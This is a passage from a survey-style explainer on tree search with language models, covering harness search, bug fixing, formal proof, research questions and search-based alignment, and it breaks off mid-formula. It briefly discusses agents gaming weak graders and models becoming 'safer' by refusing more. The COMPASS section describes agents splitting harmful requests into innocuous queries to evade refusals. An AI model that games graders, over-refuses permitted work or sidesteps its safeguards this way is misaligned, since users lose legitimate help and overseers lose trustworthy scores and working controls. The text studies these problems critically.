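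Suppose the list has only two harnesses, X with a score of 0.75 and Y with a score of 0.70, and τ is 0.05. If neither has children, HarnessFlow picks X 65% of the time. Once X has three children and Y still has none, X's chance falls to about 55%.

The coding agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, then edits the chosen harness. It can read the code, scores and task records of every earlier candidate, including those on other branches. It can also copy from a library of 21 general-purpose modules for jobs such as shortening old observations or checking the arguments of a tool call. HarnessFlow runs the edited harness five times on every validation task and adds it to the tree if it works. After 15 attempts, HarnessFlow returns the harness with the best validation score. With about 100 validation tasks, one search takes up to 8,000 agent runs, which explains why it stops at 15 candidates.

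Hong and colleagues ran this search separately for six benchmarks, with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the model inside the harness. Meta-Harness, their main comparison, also edits the full code with the same coding agent and the same 15 attempts, but it doesn't keep a search tree. These are the scores on held-out tasks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Initial harness | Codex | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
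|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench (customer support) | 63.98 | 75.91 | 74.62 | **81.83** |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 72.00 | 73.24 | 76.76 | **80.76** |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.79 | 66.15 | 66.33 | **69.49** |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 72.40 | 74.70 | 76.60 | **76.90** |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 67.10 | 68.70 | 68.80 | **75.40** |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 28.30 | 30.20 | 30.10 | **32.50** |
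| Average | 58.59 | 64.82 | 65.53 | **69.48** |

HarnessFlow's gain of almost 11 points over the initial harness is large. Its lead of about four points over Meta-Harness is harder to attribute to the tree, because HarnessFlow also had the library of modules. When Hong and colleagues repeated the search without the library on TAU2-bench, AppWorld and BigCodeBench-Hard, HarnessFlow's average fell from 65.0 to 63.4, while Meta-Harness averaged 60.5 on the same three benchmarks. This suggests that the library accounted for roughly a third of the lead. The five runs behind each score all used the same finished harness, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

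With the stronger GPT-5.4 inside the harness, HarnessFlow averaged 83.6 on three of the benchmarks, compared with 81.7 for Meta-Harness, 80.9 for Claude Code and 74.2 for the initial harness. Improving the harness therefore added more than nine points even with a strong model. HarnessFlow led Meta-Harness by 1.9 points, down from 4.8 on the same three benchmarks with GPT-5.4-mini.

With GPT-5.4-mini, HarnessFlow's harnesses also cost less to run, averaging $0.23 per task compared with $0.40 to $0.56 for the four hand-built products. These figures leave out the cost of the search.

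### One line of descent on SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix reported bugs in real software projects. The initial harness, number 0, solved 67.6% of the validation tasks. The best harness was number 10, whose ancestors were numbers 8, 4, 2 and 0.

Number 2 added retrieval of information from the project's history. Number 4 dealt with compatibility between Python interpreters. Number 8 let the agent look up code by the names of functions and other symbols, and number 10 shortened very large patches before submission. Together these changes raised the validation score to 79.2%. They build on each other, so the score doesn't measure what each would do alone.

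Attempts 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 do not appear in this line. A system that always edited its latest version could not have produced it, because number 2 came from number 0 even though attempt 1 was more recent. The last five attempts, at improving number 10 and some earlier branches, all failed.

On the held-out tasks, number 10 scored 75.4%. The initial harness had scored about the same on both sets, so the gain from the search fell from 11.6 points in validation to 8.3 on the held-out tasks. On TAU2-bench, it fell from 22.0 points to 17.9. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of 16 noisy scores, and most of the gain carried over to the held-out tasks in both cases.

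### What HarnessFlow can't do

HarnessFlow needs an automatic grader, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Many jobs have none, and a poor substitute could steer the search towards harnesses that score well without doing the job well. Zhang and colleagues tried a substitute with AFlow, using GPT-4o to score workflows that write a novel. Three human raters agreed with GPT-4o that the last of eight versions was the best. But the test covered only one novel, and GPT-4o scored six of the other versions 16 to 18 out of 20, while the human averages for those six ranged from 10 to 15.

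The other limit Hong and colleagues give is that every harness has exactly one parent. If one branch has a better memory and another has a better search tool, the tree has no operation that merges them. The coding agent can read both branches and copy code between them, but it has to identify the opportunity itself. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the tree with a graph in which a harness can have several parents.

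### How much of MCTS remains?

The four systems keep different amounts of the standard method, which *Learning to Play* (2026) illustrates with UCT selection and random playouts:

| System | How it chooses a node | How it scores a new node | Averages scores up the tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS-OPS | UCT, from the root down | Completes the program and runs it | Yes |
| AFlow | Weighted draw from a shortlist | Runs the workflow on validation problems | No |
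| Two-level skill search | UCT-like rule or weighted draw, over all nodes | Refines the skill, then tests it | Yes |
| HarnessFlow | Weighted draw from the best five | Runs the harness on validation tasks | No |

HarnessFlow has no simulated playouts because a harness, like a prompt, is complete and can be tested straight away.

Dropping the averages is a more debatable choice. HarnessFlow's score measures how good a harness is now, whereas an average over its descendants would also measure how well it responds to further edits. A harness that scores 0.68 but usually produces children above 0.75 may be a better starting point than one that scores 0.74 and whose children never score higher. HarnessFlow can still build on the good children, since they enter the top five, but their scores don't count toward their parent's.

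HarnessFlow's shortlist also discards candidates permanently, which Coulom's Go program avoided. Scores never change, so a harness that drops out of the top five can't return. A major redesign that lowers the score at first could drop off the list before the agent has had time to fix it, although its code stays available for copying.

A small budget is still a good reason to depart from UCT. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) points out that UCT produces a wide, shallow tree when a search can run only tens or hundreds of trials and the scores are close together. Such a search would rarely reach a fourth-generation harness like number 10. Some researchers adapt UCT instead, as *Agent-UCT* (2026) does by accounting for workflow cost.

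HarnessFlow retains a tree of earlier attempts, the ability to go back to them, and a balance between high-scoring and neglected options, which did better in its own tests than favouring either alone. It has no playouts or averaged values, so it is closer to an evolutionary search, in which good programs get more offspring, than to the method that played Go. The proofs about UCT don't apply to it. Zhang and colleagues offer a separate convergence argument for AFlow, but it assumes that the optimiser always has some chance of making an improvement. Under that assumption, almost any search that kept going would eventually succeed, so the argument gives little indication of what happens in 20 rounds.

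A search over harnesses can keep much more of MCTS if testing a candidate takes little compute. In *Dynamic Harness Search*, Sagar, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict how well a harness will do on a given request and how much it will cost to run. Their system, SHIFT, builds a new harness for every request by adding agents, instructions and tools one at a time. It selects steps with PUCT, averages the predicted values up the tree, and runs no harness until the search ends. The predictor needs gradient training on the results of real runs, so SHIFT is not gradient-free, though the model that does the tasks stays unchanged.

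With Gemini 3.5 Flash doing the tasks, SHIFT averaged 79.9% on six benchmarks, 7.2 points above the best of 17 other methods. Nearly all of that lead came from two benchmarks of long, tool-heavy work, where SHIFT led by 30 and 15 points. Sagar and colleagues also had the trained model build harnesses greedily, without tree search. Accuracy was about the same, but the harnesses built with tree search used about 30% fewer tokens.

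## Where has search over solution steps been applied?

Researchers have mostly applied search over reasoning traces in fields where they can evaluate a new answer with unit tests or a proof checker. Research questions usually have neither, so searches for their answers rely on weaker evidence.

### Short programs

*RethinkMCTS* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) searches over the ideas behind a program instead of its code. Each node holds a "thought", one step in a strategy for solving the problem. To score a node, the model writes a complete program from all the thoughts on the path to that node, and the system runs it on the problem's public tests.

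If the program fails any test, its reward is the share of tests it passes. If it passes them all, the model also rates how likely it is to pass tests outside the public set, and

reward = 0.8 + 0.2 × the model's rating

The rating helps separate programs that all pass a small set of tests, but it can also favor a program that fails some of them. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a program that passes every test but is rated 0.3 scores 0.86, which is less than a program that fails a tenth of the tests can score.

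The main addition to MCTS is the "rethink" step. When a program fails a test, the system divides the program into blocks, records how the variables change in each one, and asks the model which block is wrong. The model then rewrites the newest thought so that later steps don't build on a mistake. It doesn't change earlier thoughts, because the search has already collected scores for their current wording.

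These are the percentages of problems that GPT-4o-mini solved in 2024, with up to 16 rollouts per problem for the MCTS methods. APPS is a collection of programming problems at three levels, and the test used 100 from each:

| Method | HumanEval | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.2 | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| LATS | 93.3 | 50 | 45 | 19 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 93.3 | 55 | 47 | 27 |
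| RethinkMCTS | **94.5** | **59** | **49** | **28** |

Tree of Thoughts, which in this comparison also searched over thoughts but without detailed feedback or rethinking, achieved most of the improvement. RethinkMCTS beat it by two problems on HumanEval and by one to four problems at each level of APPS. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the gap on HumanEval was larger. RethinkMCTS scored 89.0%, Tree of Thoughts 84.2%, and the model alone 70.1%.

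The APPS results also depend on a generous supply of tests. Li, Xia and colleagues gave the search half of each problem's tests and kept the other half for final evaluation. Someone with two or three sample tests would have much less to guide the search. Having the model write more tests didn't solve this problem. When these tests replaced the model's rating, programs passed more of the hidden APPS tests on average, but the number of interview problems fully solved fell from 49 to 44. Some of the new tests may have been wrong.

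### SWE-Search: fixing bugs in whole projects

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall et al., 2024) applied MCTS to SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from real software projects. The agent has to find the faulty code before it can fix it, and the tests that would confirm the fix often don't exist yet. During the search, the agent can run the project's existing tests and write new ones, but it can't see the hidden tests that decide whether its fix counts.

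Each node holds a state of the work, including a version of the code and the files the agent has in view. An edge is an action, such as searching for a function, making a plan or editing a file. Every version of the code is kept in a Git repository, so the agent can go back to any earlier node by restoring that node's version.

A language model, called the value agent, scores each node. It reads all the actions so far and any test results, and it returns a number and a written explanation. The search then selects a node with a modified UCT rule:

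UCT = V + C × √(ln N / n) + α × e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ × √d

The first two terms are the usual average and exploration bonus. The others are a bonus that is largest near the root and soon fades, and a penalty that grows with d, the node's depth in the tree. Antoniades and colleagues wanted the search to consider many approaches early on, as an engineer might, before settling on one. The search also abandons a branch after several low scores in a row.

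One bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how the written explanations help. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, edited the code, ran some tests that passed, and stopped. The fix was wrong. The value agent couldn't see the hidden tests either, but it gave the node a low score because the agent hadn't tested certain unusual cases. The search returned to the parent node and passed this explanation to the agent, which wrote tests for those cases. These tests failed, and the agent's further edits fixed the bug. Without such feedback, the agent tended to repeat nearly the same action whenever the search returned to a node.

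At first, the value agent gave low scores to useful searches for the right file, apparently because it misinterpreted their purpose. Antoniades and colleagues made its scores more accurate by writing separate prompts for scoring searching, planning and editing.

A search can produce several finished fixes. Copies of a model then debate up to five of them, arguing for different fixes before a final choice. When at least one fix was correct, debate led to a correct choice 84% of the time, compared with 73% for choosing by the value agent's scores.

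The search ran for up to 100 iterations per bug, with at most three expansions of any node. These are the percentages of bugs fixed:

| Model | Agent alone | SWE-Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | **31.0** |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0 | **17.0** |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | **24.7** |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | **21.0** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6 | **17.7** |

For GPT-4o, this is a gain of 16 bugs out of 300. Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23%, but they divide each gain by the new score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives about 30%. The result for Llama is uncertain because another table in the paper lists its score with search as 21.0%.

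All five models improved, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the agent alone made only one attempt at each bug, while the search could try several fixes, and its value agent and debate added to the cost. The comparison can't show whether a few independent attempts would have done as well for the same money.

### Later results on repositories

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *SWE-Replay*, did compare their method with independent attempts. They argue that SWE-Search doesn't suit newer agents, which write their own shell scripts as they go, because its value agent needs scoring prompts for a fixed set of tools. Their method doesn't use a value agent.

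SWE-Replay makes ten attempts at each bug and saves every step. Each attempt after the first has an equal chance of starting afresh or resuming an earlier attempt partway through. To choose where to resume, SWE-Replay discards attempts whose final code broke tests that used to pass. It groups the remaining steps by the files the agent had looked at beforehand, and favours groups with few steps. Within the chosen group, it favours steps where the agent wrote many paragraphs of reasoning, since these are probably the difficult decisions. A step with six paragraphs is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with three. The agent then replaces the chosen step and continues from there to a new fix.

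Like MCTS, SWE-Replay can return to a promising point without repeating the work that led there, but it doesn't score nodes or pass values up a tree, so it isn't MCTS. On SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, it cut the cost per bug by 17% compared with ten independent attempts, from $2.88 to $2.38, and fixed about the same share of bugs (75.6% versus 75.4%). On a set of bugs in several programming languages, with the smaller Devstral Small 2, it raised the success rate from 31% to 38%.

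Ding and Zhang also tried using a language model to judge which step to resume. This fixed 54% of 50 bugs, compared with 56% for choosing a step at random and 60% for the full method. Each bug accounts for two percentage points, so these differences are weak evidence about accuracy. The difference in cost is much clearer, as the judge alone cost $1.87 per bug and raised the total from $1.53 to $3.31.

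Letting the agent choose where to search also avoids a separate scorer. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a short summary of every node in its tree. The model picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for the next stretch of work, and the program restores the code as it stood at that node. The method uses no UCT rule or numerical score.

Without extra training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model fixed 51.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified this way. The same model fixed 31.7% with FoldAgent, which delegates subtasks and keeps only a report of each. But the model almost never delegated, and most of its attempts ran out of room for text. When Li, Cheng and colleagues rewrote FoldAgent's prompt to encourage delegation, it reached 49.5%, so nearly all of the tree's apparent advantage came from the baseline's poor prompt.

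Training the model on its own searches then raised its success rate to 54.9%. This step changes the weights, so the trained system is not gradient-free. The share of attempts that returned to an earlier node also fell from 43% to 12%, which suggests that training helped partly by reducing the need to backtrack.

Training can further improve a single attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a trained agent with 32 billion parameters fixed 61.4% of the same bugs on its first attempt, and that checking and ranking several attempts raised this share substantially.

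### Formal proof

Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A user or model writes a series of tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean rejects an invalid tactic and otherwise shows the remaining goals. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the usual approach is to train a model to propose tactics and combine it with a tree search that expands them and backtracks when they fail.

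Every node in a Lean proof search tree is a valid partial proof, which is a large advantage over search in ordinary text. Lean checks each step and the complete proof exactly, but it doesn't show whether a partial proof is nearly finished or a dead end, so the search has to estimate that.

*AlphaProof*, a Google DeepMind system, makes this estimate with a trained network of 3 billion parameters (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The network takes the current goals as input, proposes tactics and predicts how many more the proof will need. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a state that needs five more tactics has a value of −5, and the search favors states that seem close to a finished proof.

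A tactic can also split a goal into several subgoals, for example the two directions of an "if and only if" statement. At most nodes, one successful tactic is enough (OR nodes), but at a split, every subgoal needs its own proof (AND nodes). If one subgoal needs three tactics and another needs five, AlphaProof gives the pair a value of −5, the value of the harder subgoal, rather than their total of −8. This encourages it to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

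The rest of the search resembles AlphaGo's, with the network's suggestions and values guiding which branch to explore. AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic, so it samples some from the network and samples more at the nodes that matter most to the search. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that AlphaProof can choose its next tactic by the visit counts at the root, as AlphaGo chose its moves.

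AlphaProof depends on training with about 80 million formal problems, which took about 80,000 days of computation on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The system as a whole therefore isn't gradient-free, although the final search leaves the weights fixed.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on millions of variants of the problem it is trying to solve. This table compares that method with a longer search. Times are averages per problem on a single TPU, and scores are percentages of problems solved:

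| Computation per problem | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 days | **58.3** | **56.1** |

Searching 360 times as long gained AlphaProof 10 to 12 points. The gain was steady, and Lean guarantees that the extra proofs are correct, but it took a lot of compute. The main training made search much more efficient. By the end of it, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, more than earlier versions could solve with far longer searches.

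At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal. Tree search was only partly responsible for AlphaProof's results, because each of its three proofs also took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Google's Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

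### A simpler search for proofs

MCTS may not be necessary for finding proofs. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, used best-first search, which always expands the unfinished proof with the highest score. The score comes only from the probabilities that the model gave to the tactics so far:

score = (sum of the log probabilities of the tactics) / L^α

L is the number of tactics, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0, every tactic lowers the total, which puts long proofs at a disadvantage. For example, a partial proof with two tactics of probability 0.5 each scores −1.39, and one with six tactics of probability 0.7 each scores −2.14, so the search expands the shorter proof. With α at 1, the scores are averages, −0.69 and −0.36, so the search expands the longer one. The method needs no value network, rollouts or exploration bonus.

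BFS-Prover, which uses best-first search, solved 72.95% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems written in formal language. This beat the published scores of rival provers that used MCTS or value networks. Xin and colleagues trained the model over ten rounds on about 900,000 statements, leaving out the easiest proofs each time, and used Lean's error messages to teach it which tactics to avoid. The result shows that a good enough model can make up for a simple search, but it doesn't prove that best-first search is better, because the systems also had different models and training.

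Other provers have since overtaken it. Hubert and colleagues list scores of 88.9% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 96.3% for AlphaProof with two minutes of search, both on a corrected version of the problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes formal proofs mixed with explanations in ordinary language. Some provers write a whole proof at once and submit it to Lean without searching over tactics, so a computer-checked proof is not in itself evidence of tree search.

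### Programs for science and machine learning

Google's 2025 system for writing research software uses tree search to write programs that can't be proved correct but can be scored. For example, a researcher can measure the error of a program that forecasts hospital admissions by running it on past data. SELA, a 2024 system that Wei and colleagues include in their 2026 survey, uses tree search for automated machine learning.

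A measured error is in some ways a better guide for the search than a test or a proof checker. Going from a program with 14% error to one with 12% is progress, even if neither is exactly correct, whereas a proof has no such intermediate score. As in prompt search, choosing the program with the best score introduces selection bias, so the winner needs to be tested again on new data.

Each candidate is a complete program, as in searches over harnesses, so MCTS needs no simulated playouts. Without them, it differs from greedy or evolutionary search mainly in how it chooses which program to edit next.

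### Questions that need research

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to read before it answers. To find out which university a film's director attended, for example, the model has to identify the director and then search again. MCTS-RAG, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), searches over both retrieval and reasoning steps, so a poor early query doesn't necessarily ruin the answer. For such tasks, Wei and colleagues list settings of three to ten documents per retrieval and a tree depth of three to five levels.

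The check is weaker here. A program can compare an answer with the documents, but the documents may be irrelevant or wrong, and a model usually has to judge whether they support the answer. Wei and colleagues describe the scores for these tasks as fragile when noisy.

Li, Cheng and colleagues tested TreeFlex on 150 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Before any extra training, TreeFlex answered 43.6% correctly, compared with 36.2% for ReAct, which follows a single line of reasoning. After they trained both systems, TreeFlex scored 48.8% and ReAct scored 41.5%.

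TreeFlex made 30.4 searches and document requests per question, and ReAct made 5.4. However, a majority vote over five ReAct runs, with 27 requests in total, reached only 44.0%, apparently because repeated runs kept finding the same material. Eight ReAct runs together read 34% of the documents that contained the relevant evidence, no more than a single TreeFlex run. Giving ReAct a memory with room for almost eight times as much text raised its score by only 1.2 points.

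The tree therefore helped mostly by finding new information, and less by choosing among answers. This may be why it worked without a reliable check. TreeFlex's advantage over ReAct was small on easy questions (92.7% vs. 90.5%) and larger on medium questions (42.0% vs. 28.5%) and the hardest ones (13.4% vs. 3.9%). Li, Cheng and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run might give a somewhat different gap.

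### Discovery without a correct answer

Some searches have no answer to check at all. A scientist with a large dataset may simply want to know what is interesting in it. *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise* (2025), by Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, proposes guiding the search by how much a result changes what one believes. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, a standard measure is

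surprise = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) × log₂((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the probability of the hypothesis before the experiment and p₁ is its probability afterwards. If an experiment raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, the surprise is 0.53 bits. If it raises it from 0.90 to 0.95, the surprise is only 0.02 bits. A search that uses this as its reward will spend little time confirming what already seemed likely, and will return to areas where results have been unexpected.

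But a surprising result may be false or unimportant. If an error in the analysis makes a well-established fact look false, its probability might drop from 0.95 to 0.05. The surprise would then be 3.8 bits, far more than in either of the other cases, so the search would favour the branch with the error. If a language model supplies the probabilities, the score also depends on the model's knowledge, so a result may score as surprising even when specialists already know it. Surprise can suggest what to look at next, but someone still has to check the result.

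### What the successful cases share

Wei and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that papers on MCTS methods routinely report gains of 10% to 40% in fields with reliable checks, such as mathematics and programming. For open-ended writing, where no check exists, search usually adds little to a strong baseline. The larger gains are over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer by picking the most likely next token at each step. They are weak evidence of how search compares with other methods that use the same amount of computation.

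The check also can't use too much computation. Wei and colleagues suggest spending roughly 20% to 30% of the total on evaluation. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, the language-model judge used 56% and brought no visible benefit. Tests and proof checkers usually avoid this problem because they take little computation to run.

The exact checks also all came from outside the model. Lean and unit tests don't share the model's errors, so they can reject an answer that the model judges correct. SWE-Search's value agent was itself a language model, and in the SymPy case it was most useful when it led the coding agent to write a test that failed.

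## How has tree search been used to align and supervise models?

Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, such as by helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones. Developers usually do this with training, which changes the model's weights. Tree search can align a model without changing the weights, either by searching over each answer as the model writes it or by searching once for a prompt that improves all of its answers. Researchers have also trained models on the results of tree search, which does change the weights.

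No answer key exists for "harmless" or "helpful", so the scores in this work come mostly from language models acting as judges.

### RAIN: taking back a harmful phrase

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, gave models a way to go back when an answer starts badly. Their search starts from the answer so far, and each node below that holds a short piece of further text. One round goes as follows:

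1. The program moves down the tree with the PUCT rule, using the model's own probability for each phrase as the prior.
2. At the end of the path, the model judges its own unfinished answer in a multiple-choice question. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The program asks twice with the options swapped, in case the model prefers option A, and averages the results.
3. The score updates the average of every phrase on the path. It also counts, with less weight, towards neighbouring phrases that have a similar meaning.
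4. The model writes several continuations, which become new nodes, and the search returns to the start.

When the score is high enough or the budget runs out, the program permanently adds the most visited phrase to the answer and begins a new search from there. It does not run playouts to the end of the answer, so the search depends on the model detecting harm early.

These are the percentages of harmless answers to a set of sensitive questions, as judged by GPT-4. "Best of 500" means the model generated 500 answers and chose the one it rated highest.

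| Model | Accuracy of the model's own judgements | One answer | Best of 500 | RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52 | 64.4 | 64.4 | **69.3** |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52 | 81.2 | 81.7 | **86.6** |
| LLaMA 30B | 81 | 82.2 | 88.1 | **97.0** |

The 30B model kept its helpfulness, while smaller models lost a little. Ten human raters found the same general pattern in another model, LLaMA-2 13B, rating 96.6% of its answers harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it.

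RAIN took about four times as long as generating one answer, whereas generating 500 answers takes 500 times as long. Li, Wei and colleagues attribute the poor result of best-of-500 to the huge number of possible answers. The scoring probably contributed too, because two yes-or-no judgements can only average −1, 0 or 1. Many of the 500 answers would therefore tie for first place, with no way to choose among them.

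The gain for the 7B models is harder to explain, since their judgements were barely better than guessing. The exploration bonus seems to matter little. When LLaMA-2-chat 13B was tested against attacks, 19% of them succeeded with the full method. Removing two other components raised this to 25%, and removing the bonus as well raised it to 27%.

RAIN also increased the share of truthful and informative answers from LLaMA-2-chat 13B from 68.5% to 72.8% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

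### DRPO: searching for an alignment prompt

RAIN has to search again for every answer. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, criticised this kind of method for the computation it needs per query. Their method, DRPO, searches once for each model and then reuses the resulting system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) and example answers.

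DRPO builds on the same kind of prompt search as PromptAgent, but uses beam search instead of MCTS. At each level, the program runs the current prompts on one question. GPT-4 first selects two to five criteria that suit the question from a list of 14, or proposes new ones, and then scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each. The reward is their average:

reward = (sum of the scores on the chosen criteria) / (number of criteria)

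If someone asks about today's news, for example, GPT-4 might choose to score the answer on helpfulness, clarity and honesty about limitations. A model that invents a clear, plausible story could score 4, 5 and 1, for an average reward of 3.33. GPT-4 then uses these scores and its comments to rewrite the prompt. The prompt it wrote for GPT-3.5 includes an instruction to be open about having no real-time data.

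At each of 20 levels, the search keeps the best two prompts and generates three rewrites of each, for about 120 prompts in total. Each level uses a single question, so an unusual one can eliminate a good prompt.

Singla and colleagues tested the results on 800 questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. An "untuned" model has only been trained to predict text, while a "tuned" model has also been trained to act as an assistant.

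| Model | Untuned, basic prompt | Untuned, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

With DRPO, the untuned versions of Mistral and Llama 2 did better than the tuned versions given a basic prompt. The untuned Llama 3 did not, although the paper claims generally that untuned models outperformed their tuned counterparts.

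Most of the improvement came from the example answers. On the tuned Mistral model, the system prompt found by search scored 3.67 alone, almost the same as the basic prompt's 3.66, while the examples alone scored 4.04. DRPO produced those examples by rewriting each one up to five times in a row, without branching. The system prompt was more useful on GPT-3.5, where it raised the score from 4.14 to 4.34 without the examples.

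The choice of search method also made little difference. Beam search scored 4.06 on the tuned Mistral model, and both greedy search and a set of 120 independent one-step rewrites scored 4.02.

These results are stronger evidence about style than about safety. The benchmark has 200 safety questions, but Singla and colleagues left out the scores because every method did well on them. GPT-4 also guided the search and graded the final test, on overlapping criteria. On the tuned Mistral model, depth rose from 2.97 to 3.68, while factual accuracy rose only from 3.64 to 3.80. The search may therefore have selected partly for writing that GPT-4 rates highly.

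### How rollouts label individual steps

Li, Wei and colleagues suggested avoiding RAIN's delay by training the model on the answers that the search finds, so that it would give similar answers without searching. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues treat such training as one of the two main uses of MCTS with language models, alongside improving answers directly.

Search can also supply the labels for training a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. Suppose a model has written the first two steps of a solution to a math problem whose answer is known. To label step two, the program has the model finish the solution eight times from that point. If six of the eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. If only one of eight continuations from step three succeeds, step three is probably a mistake.

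This method doesn't require humans to read the steps, but its labels are noisy. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.15, so the program can't reliably distinguish that step from one with a success rate of 0.60. The label also depends on the model that finishes the solution. A strong model may correct an error, which gives the faulty step a high score, while a weak model may fail after a good step.

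Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 128 rollouts. OmegaPRM, which Luo, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs fewer because it uses binary search to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. If some continuations from step 8 succeed, the mistake must come later, so the program tries step 12. If none succeed, it tries step 4. Four checks, or 32 rollouts, are enough to find the mistake. This assumes that no continuation can succeed after the mistake.

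OmegaPRM keeps the rollouts in a tree to reuse them. Its selection rule favours wrong solutions that began well, because these reveal the most about where reasoning fails. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels this way and trained a reward model on them. Using the reward model to weight a vote over many answers raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%, though some of the gain comes from voting itself.

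*rStar-Math*, which Guan, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 as a successor to rStar, alternates between search and training. In each round, a model searches for solutions to 747,000 problems. It writes Python code for every step, and the search discards steps whose code fails to run. Guan and colleagues then train the model on the best solutions and train a second model to score steps. Both models improve the next round's search, which can then solve harder problems and produce better training data.

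The scoring model learns from pairs of steps, one with a high rollout score and one with a low score, instead of predicting exact scores. This suits noisy scores, because eight rollouts can easily separate a step worth 0.9 from one worth 0.1. After four rounds, a small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH had risen from 58.8% to 90.0%. However, the final system still searched at test time, and a much larger model had supplied the solutions for the first round.

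### Safety training from searched traces

The same approach works for safety if a judge replaces the answer key. The main danger is that a model can become safer simply by refusing more, so the judge, or at least the final test, must also measure helpfulness.

STAIR, from 2025, trains a model to reason about the risks of a request before answering. Its tree search scores traces for both safety and helpfulness, and the training uses pairs of better and worse steps from the tree. Helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer but lowers the score of a harmful one, so a harmful answer can't score higher by being more useful.

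In *VisuoAlign*, Li, Zhao and Liu (2025) applied MCTS to models that take both images and text. Each node holds the conversation and reasoning so far, and the reward is a weighted sum of safety and faithfulness to the task. They trained on 10,000 traces from the search. The finished system checks the risk of each reasoning step as it answers, and refuses if the risk is too high.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of successful attacks in one benchmark fell from 0.78 to 0.33. When Li, Zhao and Liu replaced MCTS with random sampling, the share was 0.55, so tree search seems to have contributed to the reduction. A query took 1.52 seconds, compared with 0.31 for the original model.

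The VisuoAlign paper reports no separate test of helpfulness. A model that refused every request would do very well on its benchmarks, so the results don't show whether the added safety made the model less helpful. The safety scores are also hard to interpret. For the original model, the attack success rate and the "alignment safety rate" add up to 1, as expected if they were opposites. For VisuoAlign they are 0.33 and 0.92, which add up to 1.25.

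In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more fully by studying agents that search for documents before answering. Such an agent may turn a harmful request into harmless-looking queries and then combine the results into an answer that the underlying model would have refused to give. Researchers also use tree search to find unsafe behaviour like this so that developers can correct it.

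COMPASS labels the steps in these conversations by averaging the outcomes of the completions that follow them, the same arithmetic as in the 6-out-of-8 example. It then finds the earliest step whose risk passes a threshold and has the model write a safer replacement. It also corrects later risky steps and the final answer. The pairs of safe and unsafe steps go into direct preference optimisation, a training method with the loss

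loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe))])

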